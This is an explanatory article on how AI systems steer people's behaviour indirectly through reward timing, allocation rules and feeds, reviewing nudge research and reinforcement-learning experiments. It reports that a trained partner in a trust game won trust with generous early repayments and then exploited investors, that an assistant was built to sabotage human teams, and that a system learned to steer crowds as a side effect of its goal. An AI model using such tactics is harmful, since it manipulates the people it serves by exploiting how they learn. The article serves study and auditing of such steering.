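# How AI systems can steer the behaviour of populations indirectly, and when that is manipulation

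## What indirect steering is

Suppose a city wants to use an AI system to reduce the number of people in a crowded square. The system could order people to leave over loudspeakers. It could try to persuade them by sending each phone a message about the risk of a crush. It could offer five euros to anyone who leaves. Or it could start a game two streets away, without mentioning the square, and the crowd would thin as people left to play.

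Indirect steering changes what people do by altering their rewards, options, contacts or activities, without instructing them or arguing with them. The payment and the game are both examples. A command tells people what to do and relies on authority. Coercion adds a penalty for refusing or takes the other options away, as with the ignition lock that the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) mentions in *‘Hypernudge’*, which keeps a car from starting until its occupants fasten their seatbelts. Open persuasion gives people reasons to weigh. Indirect steering also leaves the decision to them, but it changes the circumstances in which they decide.

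Indirect steering can be open or secret. The city's aim is plain from the five-euro offer but not from the game. Steering is also not always wrong, as shopkeepers and teachers do it routinely. Manipulation is a wrongful kind of influence that bypasses or exploits a person's own reasoning, and whether a given case of steering amounts to manipulation is a separate and disputed question.

AI systems can steer by five main routes. With timed rewards, a system decides when, and for which choice, a person receives a prize or payment, so that one option comes to look better than another. With allocation rules, it sets how a group shares out its money, which changes what each member gains by contributing. It can work through social ties, by choosing who meets whom or by placing automated participants among the human ones. Games and other engaging activities draw people towards a place or a habit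 because they enjoy what they find there. Ranked feeds and chatbots select what people see or read next, usually to raise engagement, which means measured use such as clicks, replies or time spent. (A chatbot that makes an argument is persuading openly. One that keeps people talking through its tone and timing is steering.)

### Where the steering comes from

An empty square can have different causes. The operator, the person or body that runs the system and sets its goal, may want it empty. Yeung recounts a case of such deliberate steering, in which Facebook's researchers altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether the emotions in other people's posts would change what those users wrote.

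Steering can also arise because it helps achieve another goal. Suppose the city trains its system only to make ambulances faster. If ambulances get through sooner on evenings when a game has drawn the crowd away, training will favour starting games, though nobody at city hall asked for crowd control. The effect may also be accidental. For example, a games company might pick the spot two streets away because the phone signal is good there, and the square empties even though this does nothing for its system's goal.

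Training strengthens the ambulance system's steering because the system would score worse if the crowd stayed put. Training neither strengthens nor removes the games company's effect, since that system would score the same without it. Asking the operator about its aims will uncover a deliberate plan but reveal little about the ambulance system, so an inspector there has to work out which behaviour the goal favours. An accidental effect will be found only if someone counts the people in the square.

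### How a system learns to steer

An AI system can learn to steer people without anyone programming it to do so. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions, receives a number after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total over time. The system's objective is the quantity that training increases. For the square, an action would be a choice of game, place and hour. Cameras would count the crowd, and a smaller crowd would yield a higher number. After enough evenings, the system would favour the games that emptied the square, with no account of why they did. Because the total covers many evenings, the system might also hold back its best game on a quiet night if people tire of seeing it too often. Researchers call the number a "reward", but it is separate from the coins or prizes that people receive, and a system can get a high reward by giving out very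 few of them.

Training a system by trial and error on real crowds is slow, and most early attempts are bad. Developers therefore often train it first on simulated participants, which are models of human behaviour usually fitted to records of how people played.

How well indirect steering works depends a good deal on the model that stands in for the person being steered. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) shows this with a small task. A chooser picks between two options 100 times. A designer must place exactly 25 rewards on each option and wants the chooser to pick one of them, the target, as often as possible. The simulated chooser followed Q-learning, a formula that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option and more often picks the option with the higher estimate. The common-sense plan, which puts the target's rewards at the start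 and the other option's at the end, got the target chosen 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. A fixed schedule optimised on the formula reached 64%, and a neural network that placed each reward based on the choices so far reached 70%. A network trained on a different model of the chooser reached only 52%, less than the common-sense plan.

The 70% is therefore a best case, in which the designer knows exactly how the chooser learns. A designer can't count on knowing this about real people. In the competition that followed, with human participants, the winning algorithm also got its target chosen about 70% of the time, but Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) had designed it by hand, from the hunch that people are drawn to regularity. They describe it in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*.

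### Nudges and hypernudges

The best-studied concept related to indirect steering is the nudge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term in a 2008 book, defined a nudge as any feature of how options are presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. Their standard example is a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. Nudges are a narrower category than indirect steering. Paying people to leave a square is not a nudge, because it changes their incentives, and neither is a new rule for sharing out money. Evidence about nudges therefore applies most directly to menus, default settings and ranked feeds.

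Most nudges stay the same once they are designed. Yeung compares a speed hump with the navigation function of Google Maps, neither of which compels the driver. The hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances, whereas Google Maps uses the car's new position and live traffic data to suggest another route when a driver ignores the first. She uses the term "hypernudge" for a nudge that a system continually updates using personal data.

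Yeung describes three flows of information behind hypernudging. A person's own behaviour changes what that person sees next. Data also go back to the operator, who can store them and use them for other purposes. And trends across the whole population alter the choices each individual is offered. Hypernudges can also reach far more people at once than a speed hump, which affects only a vehicle or two at any moment, while one change by Facebook can affect millions of users. Yeung infers from how such systems work that hypernudges are extremely powerful, but the measured effects of ordinary nudges are much less impressive.

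### How strong ordinary nudges are

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) gave the first large estimate of how well nudges work. It pooled more than 200 studies, with over 450 measured effects and some 2.1 million participants, and found an average effect of d = 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.39 to 0.52. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages of the nudged and un-nudged groups, measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely people differ. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.45 means that the average nudged person scores higher than about 67% of people who weren't nudged. According to erikgahner.dk's *How effective is nudging? #3*, the team later revised 50 of the effects and removed a few that came from a retracted study. The corrected paper's average was 0.43.

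Successful experiments are easier to publish than failed ones, so an average of published results comes out too high. Mertens and colleagues saw signs of this publication bias in their data, since small studies tended to report larger effects. They calculated that severe bias would reduce their first estimate to 0.03, but judged that the data only partly supported assuming bias that severe.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought the bias was severe. They combined many statistical models of how results might go missing, giving most weight to those that best predicted the published data. They estimated an average effect of d = 0.04, with a 95% credible interval of 0.00 to 0.14 (given the models, the true average has a 95% probability of lying in that range). With an effect of 0.04, the average person who was nudged would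 score higher than about 52% of the comparison group, which is close to the 50% expected with no effect. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

For nudges as a whole, Maier and colleagues found the evidence for and against an average effect almost exactly balanced, so the estimate of 0.04 doesn't prove that nudges do nothing. They found evidence against an effect for nudges that supply information and for those that help people keep to their intentions. Other nudges, such as defaults, rearrange the options themselves, as a ranked feed also does. The estimate for those nudges was 0.12, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43, which leaves it unclear whether they have an effect.

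Some critics reject the averages. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) looked up the most extreme results among the food studies. In one, a cafeteria served pasta portions that were 50% larger and customers ate more pasta (d = 3.08). In another, an online menu listed the vegetarian dishes in a separate section and fewer people chose them (d = −0.24). The mean of those two results is hard to interpret, and the researcher who ran the pasta study replied that her experiment had involved no nudging.

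The debate continues in Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), which points out that the corrections assume a symmetrical spread of true effects. Under that assumption, a mean near zero implies that about as many nudges backfire as work, yet 91% of the observed effects are positive. Either many failures went unpublished or few nudges backfire, and the data alone are not enough to determine which. The paper's own estimate, for positive results only, is d = 0.37, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.60. That is a fair estimate for those results, but a city official about to try an untested nudge does not know in advance that the result will be positive, and needs an average that includes failures.

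Preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to their analysis before they see the data, are probably a better guide. They average d = 0.23 even without a correction for publication bias, according to *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025). The review's broader conclusion is that nobody can yet predict reliably which nudge will work where. Even defaults, the most dependable kind, sometimes fail. In one study of colonoscopies, patients who received a ready-made appointment by post turned up less often than patients who had to book their own. Nudges probably have a small positive effect on average, well below 0.43, with very wide variation.

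### What a learning system adds

When effects vary widely and unpredictably, it is hard for an official to choose one letter for everybody. A system that can test many variants and keep the ones that work has an advantage, at least in principle. It can also treat each person differently and approach them repeatedly.

*NudgeRank* (Chiam, Lim and Teredesai, 2024) describes a working example, a system that has run with Singapore's Health Promotion Board since July 2022 and sends health messages to over 1.1 million users of a mobile app. Staff write a library of messages. The system keeps a constantly updated profile of each user, with more than 130 markers such as age band and recent step count, and scores every eligible message by the rating it predicts that user would give. It then drops messages that the user has recently received or has marked as not useful. Whether the user opens or rates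 the new message affects the next choice. The messages openly encourage users to walk more, and the steering lies in who gets which one, and when. Chiam and colleagues remark that nudges have to seem to come from a human expert to work.

The NudgeRank paper reports that users took 6.17% more daily steps, exercised for 7.61% more minutes, and opened 13.1% of the messages, compared with 4% for baseline systems. All three authors work for CueZen, the company that built NudgeRank, so these are a developer's figures for its own product. The effects are modest, but they may be large enough to matter to an operator with over a million users.

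An intervention's impact depends on its reach as well as its effect size, as public health researchers Marteau, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond choice architecture*. Two of the largest "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments, ran 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, re-examined the nudge units' trials and found suggestive signs of selective reporting, so even 1.4 may be too high. If the 1.4-point figure is accurate, an average nudge that reaches one million people leads 14,000 of them to do something they would otherwise not have done. The same share of a crowd of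 2,000 is 28 people, whose absence nobody would notice.

That calculation covers a single decision, but a system that acts every day can try to influence the same people many times. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an opinion piece by academics published on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that small changes in behaviour can add up over time to much larger changes in a person's life. The effects can also wear off. NudgeRank limits how many messages a user receives in a day because people grow tired of them.

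## Timed rewards: how a system learns to bias repeated choices

An operator that deals repeatedly with the same people can steer them by timing rewards, without offering more rewards for the option it prefers. Suppose a city app offers each regular visitor 25 vouchers over a season in a crowded square and 25 in a quieter one, and visitors must go to a square to find out whether it has a voucher that evening. If the app places the quiet square's vouchers on evenings when a visitor is likely to go there, and the crowded square's on evenings when that visitor is likely to stay away from it, the quiet square will seem to offer more vouchers.

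Researchers study this with the task from Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, in which the designer must assign exactly 25 rewards to each of two options over 100 choices. On each trial, the designer may put a reward on one option, both or neither. The person learns only whether the chosen option held a reward, so the designer can hide rewards on the other option.

### How a reward goes unseen

The Q-learning formula, which stood in for the person in those simulations, shows how the bias arises. After every choice, it updates its estimate, Q, of the reward from the chosen option:

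Q(new) = Q(old) + α × (r − Q(old))

Here r is 1 if the choice earned a reward and 0 if it didn't. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single result moves the estimate. The estimate for the other option stays where it was. A second equation, the softmax rule, turns the two estimates into a probability of choosing the target, the option that the designer wants chosen:

P(target) = exp(β × Q(target)) / [exp(β × Q(target)) + exp(β × Q(other))]

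The number β sets how strongly the chooser favours the higher estimate. At β = 0 every choice is a coin flip, and at a very high β the chooser almost always takes the option that looks better. (Researchers fit the same pair of equations to lever presses, as in *Sustained MK-801 induced deficit in a novel probabilistic reversal learning task*.)

Take α = 0.5 and β = 2, and let both estimates start at zero. Five trials might go like this:

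| Trial | Reward placed on | Chance of choosing target | Choice | Result | Q(target) afterwards | Q(other) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | target | 50% | target | reward | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | both | 73% | target | reward | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | other | 82% | target | nothing | 0.38 | 0 |
| 4 | neither | 68% | other | nothing | 0.38 | 0 |
| 5 | both | 68% | target | reward | 0.69 | 0 |

Each option has now carried three rewards. The chooser has found all three on the target but none on the other option, which was empty the one time the chooser tried it. The chance of choosing the target on the sixth trial is 80%.

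The designer needed some luck, because on trial 2 the chooser had a 27% chance of picking the other option and finding the reward there. That would have raised the estimate for that option to 0.5, equal to the target's, and made the next choice 50–50 again. By trial 3 the risk had fallen to 18%. A designer therefore does better to build up a preference for the target first and place the other option's rewards afterwards. The bias also reinforces itself, because the less often people try the other option, the more rewards a designer can place there without people finding them.

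### Training a system against a model of people

People do not follow the Q-learning formula exactly. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) replaced it with a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of past events from one step to the next. On each trial, the network updates this summary with the last choice and its result, then gives a probability for each possible next choice. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. There is some evidence that the extra flexibility helps. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* reports that, in data from 862 people on a similar task with four options, such networks explained variation in choices that basic learning formulas missed.

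Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their network to the choices of 484 people, using Dan and Loewenstein's published data. The organisers' page *Model Calibration (prior to the competition)* describes 400 people whose schedules placed 25 rewards on each option at random, and another 100 whose rewards were also placed at random but split 33 to 17 between the options. So the network learned how people respond to random rewards, without any examples of people responding to a schedule built to steer them.

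The researchers then froze the network, so that it behaved like a person with fixed habits, and trained a second system against it by reinforcement learning. On every trial, this steering system received the simulated person's running summary, the probability of each choice, the trial number and a count of the rewards already placed. It could then place a reward on the target, the other option, both or neither, and it scored a point each time the simulated person picked the target. The software held each option to 25 rewards by blocking any beyond that number and by forcing the system to place the remaining ones when trials were running out. Dezfouli and colleagues trained 18 versions for up to 900,000 steps each, tested them in 2,000 simulated sessions and kept the best.

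Finally, the researchers tested the system on 157 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The frozen network updated the summary using each person's real choices instead of making choices itself, and the steering system used that summary to place the next rewards. People picked the target on 70% of trials, compared with 76.4% in simulation.

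Some loss was to be expected. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those whose records they used. They also note a more general weakness of the method: a system trained to push a model hard will drive it into situations that the original records never covered, where its predictions are poor. They kept the network small (ten internal units, according to their supplement), partly to limit this problem.

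The system learned its tactics without being programmed with them, and the researchers could identify them in simulated sessions. In one session, the system began by placing rewards on the target several trials in a row. Once the simulated person was choosing the target consistently, the system used up the other option's rewards on trials when the person wouldn't see them. It also rewarded the target less often, which saved some rewards for later with little effect on the person's choices. When the person chose the other option, the system made rewards on the target more frequent for a few trials. Another simulated person tended to try the other option once, find no reward and return immediately to the target. The system placed a reward on the other option just after each of these attempts, when the person was likely to be choosing the target again.

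These tactics depended on the model of the chooser. A system trained against simulated Q-learning choosers got them to pick the target about 73% of the time. It gave a few scattered target rewards early on and held back most of the other option's rewards until near the end. When the researchers swapped the two systems, the one trained on the human model reached only 55.2% against Q-learners, and the one trained on Q-learners reached 58.1% against the human model. *Learning to Lie* (2025) also suggests, from a different kind of experiment, that the choice of model matters. An AI assistant built to sabotage human teams lowered their scores when it relied on a model learned from data, but had no statistically clear effect when it relied on a hand-built psychological model.

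### Errors and trust

Timing can steer people without any change in rewards. In a second experiment, Dezfouli and colleagues used a 350-trial test of self-control. People had to press the space bar for a common "go" shape, which appeared on 90% of trials, and hold back for a rare "no-go" shape. The system could choose only the order of the shapes, and its objective was to cause mistakes. It had no information about how each person was responding.

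The 139 people who faced the system's ordering made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order. (Both figures leave out people with 32 or more errors.) The system spread the no-go shapes through the session but put more of them towards the end, when attention slips. Bunching them all at the end would probably have backfired, since people would have needed to stay alert only for a short time. Two extra errors in 350 trials is a small effect, though the system could change only the order of the shapes.

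The third experiment, a trust game, shows how much depends on the system's objective. In each of ten rounds, a person receives 20 units and may invest some of them with a partner. The experimenter triples the investment, and the partner decides what share to send back. Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded 232 people playing with random repayments and fitted a network to their choices. They then trained two systems to play the partner, one to earn as much as possible and the other to minimise the gap between its own final earnings and the investor's.

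The profit-seeking system began with generous repayments, which drew larger investments. It then cut the repayments sharply and sent back nothing in the last round. In a test with 209 people, it earned significantly more than a system that made random repayments. The fairness system, tested on 155 people, left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either random repayments or the profit-seeking system.

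The fairness system also had to steer people, because it could equalise earnings only if they invested enough. If a person with 20 units invests 10, the partner receives 30 and can leave both players with 20 by sending back 10. But if the person invests only 4, the partner receives 12 and ends up behind the person's 16 even after sending back nothing. The system therefore repaid generously in early rounds to encourage larger investments, and later matched its repayments to what people invested. An investor could not have told from the early generosity which system they were playing with. Both systems were trained with the same method and differed only in their objective, so a planner that wants a whole group to share fairly can use that method too.

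### The Choice Engineering Competition

In 2019, Dan and Loewenstein issued a public challenge to find the reward schedule that would most strongly bias real people's choices on the two-option task. The organisers recruited 3,521 participants on Mechanical Turk. Each participant made 100 choices under one schedule and received 40 cents plus one cent for every reward found. Participants did not know that anyone was trying to steer them. As results came in, the organisers assigned more people to the schedules that were producing the strongest bias, so the leading schedules had the largest samples.

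The competition had two tracks. Entries in the static track fixed every reward in advance and gave everyone the same sequence. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ such sequences, far too many to test on people, so a designer needs a model or good intuition. Entries in the dynamic track were programs that assigned the next rewards based on the person's choices so far.

The best entry in either track was RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), a program that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues designed by hand. It rewarded choices of the target in a pattern that people could discover. At first, every second choice of the target earned a cent. The interval then grew in stages to every third, fourth and fifth choice, before shrinking again towards the end. If a person tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they had committed to the target again. RaCaS placed the other option's rewards on trials when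 the target was also due to pay, so that someone following the pattern would have little reason to switch. Any remaining rewards went into the final trials.

People chose the target 69.8% of the time under RaCaS, about twice as often as the other option. The effect size was d = 1.16 against an even split. This is much larger than the average effects reported for nudges, but the comparison favours RaCaS because a bare laboratory task leaves out most of the other things that influence a choice. The team had submitted two nearly identical versions, which scored 70.4% and 69.2%, so the result looks solid even though luck often helps the best of many entries.

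RaCaS also cost people money. Its participants earned about 25 cents in bonuses on average, no more than they could have expected from choosing at random. Under the other schedules, people who made 40% to 60% of their choices on the target averaged 30.6 rewards, and everyone else averaged 28.6. In the RaCaS group, the averages were 28 and 24.6. People who kept trying both options could find the rewards that RaCaS had left for the end, while those who stuck to the pattern missed them. The 3.4-cent difference is small next to the 40-cent fee, but these participants were trying to collect as many rewards as they could.

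### Models or psychology

The organisers and the RaCaS team drew opposite lessons from the competition. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concludes that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape behaviour in the task. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule was based on CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration), a model that combines several habits of choice, and did significantly better than schedules based on Q-learning or intuition. Ori Plonsky, who designed CATIE with Ido Erev, co-wrote *Behavior engineering*.

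In the 2019 simulations, schedules designed for CATIE barely changed the choices of a Q-learning chooser. With real people, the ranking reversed, and schedules designed for CATIE worked better than those designed for Q-learning. The simplest explanation is that people on this task behave more like CATIE than like Q-learning.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues instead credit the psychological principle that people find regularity rewarding in itself. The idea came from watching colleagues try out early schedules. In the blog post *Behind RaCaS*, one of the designers recalls that these testers kept saying they had worked out the logic, and seemed drawn to the feeling of understanding the pattern as much as to the rewards.

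The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they probably concern different tracks. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe the organisers' 2023 preprint as covering the static track. If the 2025 conclusion also concerns that track, a model-based schedule was the best of the fixed sequences, while RaCaS won overall. The model's lead in the static track was narrow. The RaCaS team's static entry, built on intuition, drew about 64% of choices, and *Behind RaCaS* reports that it did not differ significantly from the winner.

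One version of RaCaS beat the static winner by 3 to 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Some of that lead must come from adapting to each person, which no static schedule can do. RaCaS also beat the other dynamic entries, which is better evidence for its design. But the design combined an attractive pattern with well-hidden rewards. To separate their effects, researchers would need to compare programs that hide rewards equally well and differ only in how regular their patterns are. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues call for such tests and acknowledge that a feeling of control or a dislike of uncertainty could also explain their result.

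Dezfouli and colleagues' system reached 70% on the same task with no instruction to offer a pattern, so a designer probably doesn't need this principle to get a bias of that size. The two figures come from separate experiments, so we can't tell from them which approach is stronger. But they do show that a careful human designer with no trained model could get about as far as a learning system on a task this simple. The learning system's advantage is that the same training method also worked on the self-control test and the trust game, whereas RaCaS would need a new design for each.

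### Finding a steering schedule in behaviour logs

Someone who sees only their own results will struggle to notice a schedule that hides rewards by adapting to each person. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for traces of steering in records of people's choices. The method relies on very small recurrent networks, with only four internal units, which researchers can inspect more easily than large ones. *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2024) had similarly applied small networks to human choices.

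The central idea is a fixed point, a preference that stays the same when the network receives the same event again. If the network repeatedly receives the event "chose option A, got nothing", for example, its preference between the options will shift each time and may eventually settle at the fixed point for that event. A fixed point is an attractor if nearby values drift towards it. A person's fixed points describe where their preferences tend to go after each kind of result.

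On the two-option task, George and colleagues found that the fixed point for an unrewarded choice of one option moved from −0.24 under ordinary schedules to +1.11 under a steering system. If these values are log-odds, as seems likely from the units used elsewhere in the work, the probability of choosing the option favoured by positive values rose from about 44% to about 75%. Randomly reshuffling the data would produce a shift this large less than one time in a thousand. The direction of the shift makes sense if the option is the target, because people learn under a steering schedule to stay with the target through stretches without reward.

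An auditor would fit a small network to each user's behaviour log, calculate the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flag users whose value lies outside the range found among people on ordinary schedules. George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed points before any steering predicted how susceptible that person would be, with a correlation of −0.60. The roughly 36% of people who resisted had started out nearly indifferent between the options. An auditor could use such a measure to protect the most susceptible users, but an operator with the same logs could use it to target them.

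This research is at the workshop stage and covers two laboratory tasks, the two-option task and the go/no-go test. It has not yet settled how steering changes people's decisions. One abstract by George and colleagues describes a change in the "entire attractor landscape" of a person's decisions. Their other abstract reports a narrower effect on the two-option task, where the fixed points for unrewarded choices moved significantly but those for rewarded choices did not (p = 0.396). The narrower effect would be easier to audit, because an auditor would know to check the fixed points for unrewarded choices. On the go/no-go test, however, the fixed point for no-go trials changed sign, from −2.81 to +1.32, and the one for go trials split into several unstable points, so an auditor would have to look for a different signature in each task.

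An audit of a real service would also need a low rate of false alarms. Suppose one user in a thousand is on a steering schedule, and the test catches every such user but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then flag about ten unsteered users for every steered one. Averages over large groups would be more reliable, but they require an unsteered comparison group, which a service that steers all its users doesn't have. Preferences also change for ordinary reasons, such as a new price or a better product, and neither laboratory task included such influences.

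### From one-cent rewards to ordinary life

The city cannot predict from the laboratory results how well its vouchers would work. A participant's whole bonus was about 25 or 30 cents, and a wrong choice cost at most one cent. With so little at stake, people may settle for the first plan that seems to work. They might search more carefully if they stood to lose an evening or a day's pay with each choice, but these experiments did not test that.

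The two options were also identical apart from their rewards, so participants had no other reason to prefer either. A schedule that moves people from 50% to 70% under those conditions might have little effect on someone who lives beside the crowded square or whose friends meet there. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that RaCaS may be weaker in real settings, but argue that it could also be stronger than the competition showed, because several of its design choices were arbitrary and could be improved.

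Shops and apps can do more to influence choices than the task allowed. The task fixed the number of rewards at 25 per option to isolate the effect of timing, but a shop or an app can offer more for the option it wants people to take. It may also have months of records on each person, while the competition's programs had at most 99 earlier choices. However, a session of 100 choices doesn't show whether the preference would last until the following week.

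The biggest difference between the experiment and a population may be that each participant played alone and could discover hidden rewards only through their own experience. Visitors to the two squares can talk to one another, so one person who finds a voucher in the crowded square can tell everyone else where to look.

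## Allocation rules: how a trained planner changes what a group does

A reward schedule works on one person at a time, while a rule for sharing money works on a whole group, because what each member gains depends on what the others do. Suppose the city wants a lively market in the quieter square and starts a fund for the stallholders there. Each month it divides the fund among them, and a levy on their sales refills it. Stallholders can spend their share on lights and music that draw customers to every stall, but the city doesn't tell anyone how much to spend. If everyone gets the same share whatever they spend, a stallholder can pocket the money and rely on the neighbours' lights. If the city gives more to those who spent more last month, a stallholder who pockets the money gets a smaller share the next month.

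Economists call the choice of such rules mechanism design. The designer looks for rules under which people who pursue their own interests will produce the outcome the designer wants. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a sealed-bid auction. Suppose a buyer thinks a painting is worth €100. If the winner pays their own bid, a bid of €100 brings no gain, so the buyer will bid less. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, the buyer does best to bid exactly €100. A lower bid wouldn't reduce the price and might lose the painting to someone who bid €90, while a higher one might win it for €110. The second-price rule therefore gets honest bids from buyers who care only about their own gain.

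That result assumes buyers who reason correctly, and theorists can't work out the best rule for much more complicated cases. Even for two bidders and two items, they have only a partial solution. Some researchers have therefore turned to machine learning. They train a system to act as a social planner, which sets the rules or payments for a group and takes no part as an ordinary member. (Other planners change who deals with whom, which is a different route.)

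### Two loops of learning

People change their behaviour in response to a planner's rule. If the planner adapts at the same speed as they do, it is always fitting its rule to behaviour that has since changed. Tacchetti and colleagues compare this to two pedestrians who collide because each steps the same way to avoid the other.

One remedy is to nest one learning loop inside another. In the inner loop, the players adapt to a fixed rule. In the outer loop, which runs more slowly, the planner gets a score for how the games turned out, changes its rule a little and starts again with a fresh batch of players. The score then reflects how players behave once they have adjusted to the rule.

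The Good Shepherd, a planner that Tacchetti and colleagues describe, learned this way. It led simulated players to stable, desirable outcomes in standard games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. In a game about sharing money, it also found a rule that encouraged simulated players to contribute, and the rule also worked with new groups of people playing for real money.

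### A pool that can run dry

The most detailed evidence from human groups comes from *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team mostly at Google DeepMind. In its game, four players share a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, the planner offers each player some of the pool. Players keep as much of their offer as they like as earnings and return the rest. The game multiplies whatever they return by 1.4 and puts it back in the pool. Anything above 200 is lost, and a pool that reaches zero never recovers.

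If the planner hands out the whole pool, the group can keep it full by returning 1/1.4 of what it receives, or about 71%. That means returning 143 of every 200 units and keeping 57 each round. Each player would earn more by keeping a larger share while the others maintain the pool, but if everyone does this, the pool shrinks.

Koster and colleagues compared their planner with a family of simple rules:

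e_i = w × R/p + (1 − w) × R × c_i/Σc

Here e_i is the offer to player i, R is the size of the pool, p is the number of players, c_i is what player i returned in the last round and Σc is the total that all players returned in that round. The number w sets how equal the offers are. At w = 1, everyone gets a quarter of the pool (the equal rule). At w = 0, each player's offer is proportional to what they returned in the last round (the proportional rule). The mixed rule sets w at 0.5.

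*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reproduces the screen players saw after one round. Each of the four players had received 50 units. One had returned 14, another 28, and the other two nothing. These 42 units grew to 58.8, which became the new pool. The table also shows what each rule would offer next.

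| Player | Returned | Kept | Next offer, equal rule | Next offer, mixed rule | Next offer, proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 36 | 14.70 | 17.15 | 19.60 |
| B | 0 | 50 | 14.70 | 7.35 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 50 | 14.70 | 7.35 | 0 |
| D | 28 | 22 | 14.70 | 26.95 | 39.20 |
| Total | 42 | 158 | 58.80 | 58.80 | 58.80 |

Under the equal rule, a returned unit adds 1.4 to the pool, but the player who returned it gets back only a quarter of that, or 0.35. A player who looks one round ahead will return nothing. The mixed rule raises the figure to 0.875, which is still a loss. Under the proportional rule, a player gets back the full 1.4, as A and D do in the table, so returning money is profitable.

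But the proportional rule also in effect splits the shared pool into four separate accounts, and an account that reaches zero stays there. B and C have nothing to return in the next round, so their next offer will be zero as well. Koster and colleagues call this a poverty trap. Once the pool is full, the rule divides a fixed 200 units among the players according to their relative returns, so even a careful player who returns a sustainable 71% can get a shrinking share if another returns 90%.

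### The planner's first test

Koster and colleagues first recorded 537 games, most of them under versions of the simple rule or an early prototype of the planner. They trained recurrent neural networks on these records to predict how much a player would return, given the current offers, everyone's last returns, the size of the pool and the history of the game. They then used four of these networks as simulated players and trained the planner in games with them, over 500,000 updates. The planner received much the same information as the networks and decided what fraction of the pool to offer each player and what fraction to hold back. It was trained to maximise the total amount that the four players kept over 40 rounds, regardless of who kept it.

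Experiment 1 tested the trained planner and the three simple rules on 640 people in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each. Nobody explained the rules to the players, but they could all see one another's offers and returns. Each game lasted 40 rounds, but players didn't know this, and they were paid only for the rounds up to a randomly chosen one. This gave them less reason to wait until the end to take what they could.

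In the table of results, the Gini coefficient measures how unequal the players' total earnings were. It is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person in a large group earns everything.

| Rule | Total kept by players | Gini coefficient | Pool lasted to round 40 | Lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | lowest | about 0.1 | 5% of games | 5% |
| Mixed | low | about 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
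| Proportional | highest of the simple rules | just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
| Trained planner | about 150% above proportional | just over 0.2 | 65% | probably 55% |

(The paper gives the last figure as "55% of these", which could refer to all 40 games or to the 26 that lasted. Only the first reading gives a whole number of games.)

Most pools under the equal and mixed rules collapsed and left everyone with little, so the low Gini coefficients under those rules are not evidence of success. The proportional rule is a more useful comparison because it kept the pool from collapsing about as often as the planner did, but none of its surviving games still had all four players. The planner kept more people in the game and they earned far more in total, although part of its lead came from the weakness of the three rules it faced.

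### Exclusion and return

Koster and colleagues inferred the planner's policy from the offers it made. When the pool was low, the planner gave little or nothing to players who had returned nothing. It typically excluded them for one to five rounds, then made them a more generous offer, which gave them enough to start returning money again. The proportional rule excludes such players permanently, while the equal rule keeps giving them a share until the pool runs out.

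The planner's offers also became more equal as the pool grew. To check that the pool itself drove this change, the researchers gave the planner false pool sizes in simulated games. It made harsher offers when the false figure was low and more equal ones when it was high.

Koster and colleagues found that the planner's offers were most closely related to what players returned in the same round, whereas the proportional rule's offers depended entirely on the previous round. They take this as evidence that generous offers led players to return more. That is plausible, but part of the relationship is automatic, because a player who receives five units can't return ten.

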